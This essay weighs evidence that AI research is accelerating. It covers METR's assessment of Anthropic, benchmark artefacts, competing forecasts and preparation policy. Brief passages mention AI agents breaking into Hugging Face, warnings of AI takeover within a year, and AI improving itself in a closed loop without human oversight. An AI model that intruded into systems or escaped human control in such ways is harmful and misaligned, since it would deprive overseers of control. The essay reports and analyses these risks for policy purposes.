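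Soon after METR published its findings, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of progress doubled in 2024 mainly at OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's pace did not jump in 2024 but about doubled in late 2025, a change also visible in Epoch's public index. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, and the field as a whole is not moving four times as fast as it was before 2024. Anthropic's speedup might simply come from training reasoning models at large scale, which OpenAI did earlier.

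These separate dates are also evidence that an uneven scale did not cause the acceleration. An uneven scale should bend both companies' curves at the same level, but Anthropic's models passed the level of OpenAI's break without speeding up, and sped up later, at a higher level. The data for each company are sparse, so this is not conclusive.

If nostalgebraist is right, the trend break is real but provides little evidence about an intelligence explosion, because a company can adopt a new training method only once. The slope should stay at its new level. If AI's help is the main cause and keeps increasing, the slope should keep rising. Data from 2027 should help distinguish between the two explanations.

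METR also had evidence that it could not publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The true case could therefore be stronger than the public one, as Mowshowitz believes. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

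Public summaries can also give a different impression from private figures. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Both statements are true, but most readers would not guess 1.97 from the public wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

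### A straight line at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon Safety and Security Report (October 2026) found roughly linear progress over two years on the company's own index, although AI wrote more than 75% of the company's code. This seems at first to contradict METR.

But METR's figure of 1.9 is for Anthropic. If only Anthropic sped up, we would expect a smaller speed-up across all companies' models combined, which is what METR found. The two companies also use different indexes, so their slopes are not in the same units.

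The "roughly linear" trend in DeepMind's index is good evidence against a doubling of the pace at DeepMind that lasted a year, but weak evidence against a smaller or more recent speed-up. Suppose the index had been rising by 15 points a year. If the pace had doubled halfway through the two years, the index would have gained 15 points in the first year and 30 in the second. A straight line between the first and last scores would then be 7.5 points too high in the middle, which would be hard to miss. If the pace had instead risen 1.4-fold for only the last six months, the total gain would be 33 points instead of 30, and errors in the scores could easily hide that difference.

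The straight line starts in October 2024, when reasoning models were already arriving and six months after the break that Ho and colleagues found. It is therefore compatible with a pace that had recently doubled and then held steady. It is also compatible with exponential growth in time horizons, as in the made-up series above.

An index may tend to produce straight lines. As dprkay suggests, people design benchmarks in response to the latest models, and companies then train their models to do well on those benchmarks. If this process spreads the models evenly across the scale, it could conceal an acceleration at DeepMind as well as distort the one at Anthropic. The best test would be to run both companies' models, including the unreleased ones, on both sets of benchmarks. If Anthropic's models showed a break on DeepMind's index and DeepMind's showed none on Anthropic's, the difference would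 come from the companies rather than the benchmarks.

The share of code that AI writes also doesn't settle whether the acceleration is real, since AI's help may only make up for ideas getting harder to find.

### What the benchmarks leave out

On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

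On METR's best-known measure, the whole field had barely accelerated. The doubling time fell from about 4 months in METR's original chart to 3.6, a speed-up of about 1.1 times, far less than the 1.9 times at Anthropic. The two speed-ups cover different models and tasks, and the doubling times are approximate.

METR also tested work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but designing good evaluations is part of AI research, and an index of tasks with checkable answers would not measure failures at it.

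Long tasks are also hard to calibrate, because someone has to find out how long they take people. Even in METR's earlier set, the times for 29% of tasks were experts' estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10% in its tests. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time, for instance if METR recruited stronger programmers to attempt the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

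Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is much larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI tasks inside their companies. Extrapolating from Epoch's index, he estimates that the best models of September 2026 had an 80% chance of completing a benchmark task that takes a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models on both kinds of task, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

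A large gap in level is not evidence for or against acceleration, because a horizon can double every four months whether it starts at 10 minutes or 10 hours. Naam's more relevant claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. But four months is a short period, and an 80% success rate is a demanding standard for real work. If more than a fifth of the requests at a company are unclear or impossible, no model could meet it. Still, his figures are a reason to doubt that an acceleration on benchmarks fully carries over to ordinary research.

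### A pole in the number of papers

The software developer Cam Pedersen looked for a literal singularity in the data. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen (2026) fitted hyperbolas to five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- the amount of AI output that a dollar buys
- the intervals between major model releases
- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot
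- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI over the previous twelve months

Each hyperbola had the form y = k/(T − t) + c, where T is the date of the pole. Over a limited period, a hyperbola with a very distant pole is almost a straight line. If the data are linear, the fit therefore keeps improving as T moves further into the future, and the "date of the singularity" is just the latest date the analyst allows. Pedersen counted a pole as genuine only if the fit was best at a particular date and worse at later ones.

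Only the number of papers about emergence passed the test. The curve fitted to it goes to infinity on a Tuesday in 2034, and leaving out any of the other series does not change that date. When a reader found three mistakes in the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. He concluded, half in jest, that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them is accelerating.

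The result about papers fits the artefact view fairly well, since interest in a subject can grow much faster than the subject itself. A paper arguing that emergence is a mirage would raise the count as much as one reporting a new ability. But the other half of Pedersen's conclusion doesn't follow, because his series could not have shown an intelligence explosion even if one had begun. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so they could never approach infinity, however capable the models became. The Copilot series has only two points, which a hyperbola of this form fits perfectly for any T. Pedersen took the logarithm of the output per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential growth.

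### Measurements that don't depend on the scale

Researchers can measure acceleration more safely by recording when an AI system first completes each of a set of difficult tasks than by comparing scores, because changing the scale doesn't change the dates. They have to choose the tasks in advance, since people who pick milestones afterwards can produce almost any pattern.

Shorter gaps between achievements do not by themselves show acceleration. If AI takes twelve months to get from task A to task B and six months from B to C, it may have sped up, or C may be only slightly harder than B. Comparing the same interval twice avoids this problem. If one company took twelve months to get from A to B and another later took six, the second was faster however difficulty is measured, though it may have learned from the first. Researchers could also ask forecasters to predict in advance when AI will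 reach each achievement. If AI then beat the predicted dates by growing margins, that would suggest either that progress had accelerated or that the forecasters had underestimated the trend from the start.

Another option is to fix the level of performance and measure how much computing power it takes to train a model that reaches it. Ho and colleagues estimate that this amount falls about sixfold a year, but their method depends on the index, and their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Retraining models with the methods of different years would be slower but more direct. It would count the operations needed to reach the same test score. If that number fell to a third after one year and to a tenth of that after the next, software progress would have accelerated. The test would miss methods that help only very large models, unless someone paid to train some.

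Revenue has a natural unit too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Combined revenue can show this faster-than-exponential pattern even when each company grows at a steady rate. Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Progress on a capability index can also appear to accelerate in this way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

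None of these measurements would show whether AI caused the acceleration. METR had to estimate AI's contribution from interviews and internal data. A company could test it by giving teams similar research projects, randomly assigning each team the newest model or a year-old one, and counting the days until each team reached a result the company had specified beforehand. If the newest model saved more time in each year's trial than in the previous year's, AI's contribution would be growing, regardless of what the index showed.

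## What each view implies for forecasting and preparation

Nobody has yet run a trial like that, so companies and governments have to decide how to prepare while people still dispute the size and cause of the acceleration. The three views lead to different forecasts and different estimates of how much time there is to act.

### Forecasting from the feedback

If the Singularity is a real event, its timing depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, so forecasters try to measure that speedup and project it forwards. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027.

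The group forecasts when AI will pass certain milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A later milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The group first estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a horizon such a system needs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his guess at the required horizon from three years of human work to one because a new model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

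By August 2026 the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how quickly the uplift minus 1 doubles, since an uplift of 1 means no help. Suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months. The uplift would reach 5 after 18 months and 9 after two years. If the extra doubled once a year instead, an uplift of 5 would take three years. The doubling time therefore affects the forecast more than the choice of target does.

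The group then moved its dates about a year earlier because of METR's report. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

### Superintelligence within a year?

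Cotra's extrapolation gives an even earlier date. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes its main steps. About a year's worth of progress took AI from speeding up research modestly to roughly doubling the pace of progress. If another year's worth of progress doubles the pace again, that doubling would take only six months at the current, doubled pace. The next would take three months and the one after that six weeks, and the whole series would add up to one year.

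Cotra calls this reasoning naive and expects a limit on software efficiency to stop the process before it reaches infinity. But she thinks that limit is very far away, so the extrapolation still leads to "extreme superintelligence" within the year.

Her steps hold the pace constant until each doubling is complete. If the pace rose continuously, the equation would be dP/dt = 2 × 2^P, where t is time in years and P is progress from now on, measured in years' worth at the old pace. P would then become infinite after 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.72 years, or just under nine months.

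The extrapolation depends most on assuming that every doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress. The table shows what happens if later doublings take more.

| Progress needed for each further doubling of the pace | Next doubling | Second | Third | All further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one year's worth at the old pace | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 1 year |
| 50% more each time | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months | 3 years |
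| Twice as much each time | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | no limit |

The bottom row has no pole, although the pace still doubles every year. Nobody can tell yet which row is right, because the pace has doubled only once with AI's help, and one doubling gives no information about whether the next will be harder.

The extrapolation would also fail if the speed-up came mainly from a new training method, which a company can adopt only once, or if researchers ran short of computing power for experiments. Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but for these reasons only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

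Others who take the extrapolation seriously also accept that it may fail. Häggström quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and thinks it more likely than not within three years.

Dropping the assumption that the speedup compounds may not change the forecast date very much. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that even if the doubled pace is a one-time jump, reasonable extrapolations reach superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. That claim depends on benchmark progress carrying over to work like military strategy and running a business, which is much less certain.

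### Acting before the evidence is clear

On Cotra's schedule, one year remains when AI has doubled the pace of progress, six months when it has quadrupled it, and three months when it has multiplied it by eight. A government that waits for another doubling to be sure therefore uses up half its remaining time. This is the main reason supporters of the event view want to prepare in advance.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold meant to give early warning. The company would reach it by having a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubled, so that one year brought as much as two would have before. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

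The second condition is that Anthropic "observe or expect" such a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's securities filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had missed one this way before and might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

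Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmark results come after the research that produced them. But outsiders cannot check an expectation the way they can check a measurement. Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR lists forecasts about future models among the material it could not publish.

A warning is also useful only if people respond to it well. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans stronger security and more systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, meaning they reliably do what people intend. The Chinese report *Anthropic May Soon Reach the Threshold for Significantly AI-Accelerated R&D* (Yang, 2026) adds that the company has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without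 meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible.

Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise read the original filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will not slow down alone. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still evaluating the implications, so it is still unclear what meeting the threshold will change.

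Preparation also has to go beyond AI companies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face a rapid series of important decisions that are hard to reverse, which the paper calls grand challenges. Its examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that depend on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings whose welfare might matter morally.

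The history of nuclear weapons shows why the pace of technological change matters. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature thirty years later. If technology had moved ten times as fast, physicists and engineers would have done those thirty years of work in three, but diplomats would still have negotiated at their usual speed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people need to do more than align superintelligent AI, because they cannot always leave these challenges for it to solve. Some will arise before such AI exists, and some opportunities will close early. For example, if a small group used advanced AI to seize a government, better advice on preventing coups would be of little use a year later. Rules on who controls a company's most capable models therefore have to be in place before the models exist, while plans for sharing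 new wealth can probably wait a little longer.

They expect very rapid technological progress once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if it never improves its own software and the supply of computing power stops growing. Their argument therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion, despite the paper's title, and someone who rejects Cotra's extrapolation could still accept most of their list.

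### Forecasting quantities instead of a date

If the Singularity is an artefact, there is no date to find, and forecasters do better to predict things that anyone can check later. In a conversation reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Anyone will be able to check these predictions by the end of 2027, whereas two people who disagree about the Singularity may also disagree about whether it has happened.

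The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects no discontinuity even if AI can do 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs. He thinks people would hand over any task they could specify and spend their time on the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to write down.

Narayanan's precedent is programming, where many people expected output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. He says many companies have since reached that point, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. This is useful evidence, but doubled progress at Anthropic is more than a moderate change, and the company has not yet automated every research task.

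Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, suggest how to prepare if there is no sudden break. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, so they don't hold the artefact view in Kelly's form. But they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly without being separate intelligent agents.

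Kapoor and colleagues look for what holds AI's effects back and then ask whether people should change it. For example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Others reply that clinical trials take years, however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply but think the analysis should start there. They ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by allowing computer simulations to do part of the work.

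They also test claims about recursive self-improvement by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which should provide an early warning that doesn't depend on easily checked tasks.

This approach has an advantage if organisations are the bottleneck, because the delays that slow AI's benefits also give society time to adapt. But some dangers aren't subject to these delays. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, didn't need anyone's approval, as a new drug does. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this problem by making resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, central to their plan. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks.

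Narayanan makes one exception to gradual adaptation: a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people. He thinks the human bottleneck helps people stay in control, and that such a loop could weaken that control. He considers the loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. Supporters of the event view could back such a rule for their own reasons.

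### Access to information

On the standpoint view, the prediction horizon is nearest for people outside the laboratories. This fits well with the events of November 2026, when even the professional forecasters at the AI Futures Project first learned how much Anthropic's progress had sped up in late 2025.

A fixed delay matters more as progress accelerates. If outsiders learn about a company's work six months late and progress is four times as fast as before, they miss as much progress as two years used to bring. A rule that requires a report every six months therefore becomes less informative when people need it most. A regulator could instead require a report whenever a company's capability index rises by a set amount.

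Linch wants governments to place independent and official evaluators inside the leading companies and to compel companies to release the evidence they have redacted. Evaluators who can read everything but publish little would give a government more of what insiders know, but would leave the public uninformed. Publishing the evidence would help everyone, but it might also help competitors speed up their research, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions.

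Better access has limits, because even insiders with far more information than the public can disagree about what has already happened. Anthropic recognised an earlier acceleration only in retrospect. According to Zinner, METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

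### The forecasting record

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked how well different groups had predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

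| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
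| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem (AI researchers) | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | none yet | none yet |

The mathematics forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

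The errors are less independent than they look. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, so every forecast that depended on this question was wrong for the same reason. These errors show that people underestimated a trend, but not that AI was speeding itself up.

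Todd also misread his charts because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, since both double the score. A score that doubles every four months goes from 2% to 32% in 16 months, but someone who sees it gain two points in the first four months and assumes the same gain every four months might expect only 10%. This is the opposite of the error that critics like Kelly warn about, in which charts make steady growth look explosive.

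*AI 2027* did better than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. They later raised this to about 75%. If the whole scenario slowed proportionally, its 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65%, and from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%.

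Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, though Todd also considers it one of the most accurate forecasts. Its record covers only the years before the predicted takeoff, and von Foerster's formula also fitted the population data well for decades before it failed.

Only the table's forecast about GDP and employment supports the view that society will change gradually. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on either by now, and they were right. People who expected fast progress in AI have predicted test results and revenue well.

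Forecasts of more distant milestones remain far apart. After METR's report, Erdil's median forecast for full automation was still 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030 and cited METR's findings among his evidence.

It's hard to know how much forecasters' track record should change these dates. The researchers in the 2024 survey expected a major mathematics result to take about 29 years, and it took less than two. If the wait until 2040 shrank by the same factor, full automation would arrive before the end of 2027. If Erdil is as accurate as forecasters have been about GDP, full automation will arrive around 2040. It also depends on the slowest tasks, so AI could take over most other tasks long before then.

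### Measures that don't depend on the answer

Smith writes that nearly every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco and on technology blogs is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He has come to doubt that this is the right discussion.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides claims that AI will improve itself or become superintelligent into a part about where the technology is going and a part about how fast and how far it will go. Most of the argument over the Singularity is about speed and scale, so measures that depend mainly on direction should appeal to people on all sides.

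Davidson estimates that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even without further acceleration, which gives a minimum to prepare for. At three times the present pace, a law that takes five years to pass and apply would take effect after fifteen years' worth of progress at today's rate.

The research organisation RAND has proposed a strategy for the United States based on keeping options open. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the proposal. RAND considers seven possible strategies. They range from racing ahead to a verified global halt, and one of them is to build remote, self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails. The best choice depends on questions that nobody can answer yet:

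- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can cooperate to restrain development
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether technology controls can suppress a rival's AI programme

RAND therefore recommends spending money now on measures that would be useful under several answers, including AI safety research, ways to monitor AI development at home and abroad, tools to verify international agreements, and emergency plans. Clark thinks present American policy resembles spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

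Some options disappear if nobody maintains them. For example, a government can choose a verified halt only if inspectors can already detect secret training runs. Keeping that option open means paying for verification tools years before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

| Measure | Use if there is an explosion | Use if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside AI companies | detect acceleration before it shows in public results | check companies' ordinary safety claims |
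| Protection of AI models against theft | stops others from copying the most dangerous systems | protects valuable software from criminals and spies |
| Defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | limit the harm from weapons that AI helps to design | limit the harm from human attackers and natural diseases |
| Tools to verify limits on AI training | make a treaty possible in time | support narrower agreements |
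| Emergency plans and faster legal procedures | save weeks when there are few to spare | help with other crises |
| A long pause in AI development | gives safety research time to catch up | little, and it delays AI's benefits |

The first five measures are worth considering on every view, although people will disagree about how much to spend on them. The value of a pause, by contrast, depends heavily on whether an explosion is close. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. Someone who expects organisations to slow AI's effects for decades would see far less reason to pause.

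### The cost of being wrong

Preparing for an explosion that never comes wastes money and may delay useful technology. Failing to prepare for one that does come could do much more harm. A simple rule is to adopt a measure if p × B is greater than C, where p is the probability of an explosion, B is the loss that the measure would prevent if one happened, and C is its cost.

In their conversation with Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Suppose a measure costs $5 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if this happened. Its expected benefit is $20 billion at Erdil's probability and more than $50 billion at Kokotajlo's, so both should support it. Even at a probability of 6%, the expected benefit would slightly exceed the cost. If the measure cost $30 billion,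 only Kokotajlo should support it.

That helps explain why the two agreed on much of the practical question while disagreeing about the explosion. Both thought the world needs a sensible plan. Patel added that if the plan requires a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China. Measures that would be useful even without an explosion are easier still to justify.

The rule works less well when the possible loss is human extinction. If B is almost unlimited, even a tiny p seems to justify any measure, however large C is, and the answer depends entirely on guesses about p and about whether the measure would work. Some preparations could themselves cause a disaster. Under one strategy on RAND's list, the United States would halt its most advanced AI development and, if necessary, destroy foreign AI programmes, which could start a war. For a measure like that, C may be as large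 as the loss it is supposed to prevent.

Excessive caution also does harm. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, although these are safer than human drivers. If a pause delayed an effective drug by a year, some patients who could have lived would die. But people can end a pause that proves unnecessary, while they might be unable to reverse an AI takeover. This asymmetry favours caution when the danger is plausible and permanent, but only if the pause works. If one country stopped while its rivals carried on, it would suffer most of the harm from pausing and gain little time.

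It is reasonable to wait for better evidence before starting on a measure if the warning is likely to leave enough time to complete it. A government that can write an emergency plan in three months and expects a year's warning can wait up to nine months after the warning to start. But if engineers need two years to build tools for verifying a treaty, the same warning comes a year too late. On the artefact view, there should be plenty of warning because society changes slowly, whereas on Cotra's extrapolation there may be less than a year left. A government that cannot decide between these views should start with the cheap measures that take longest to build, and keep the expensive ones that it can introduce quickly, such as a pause, ready for use.
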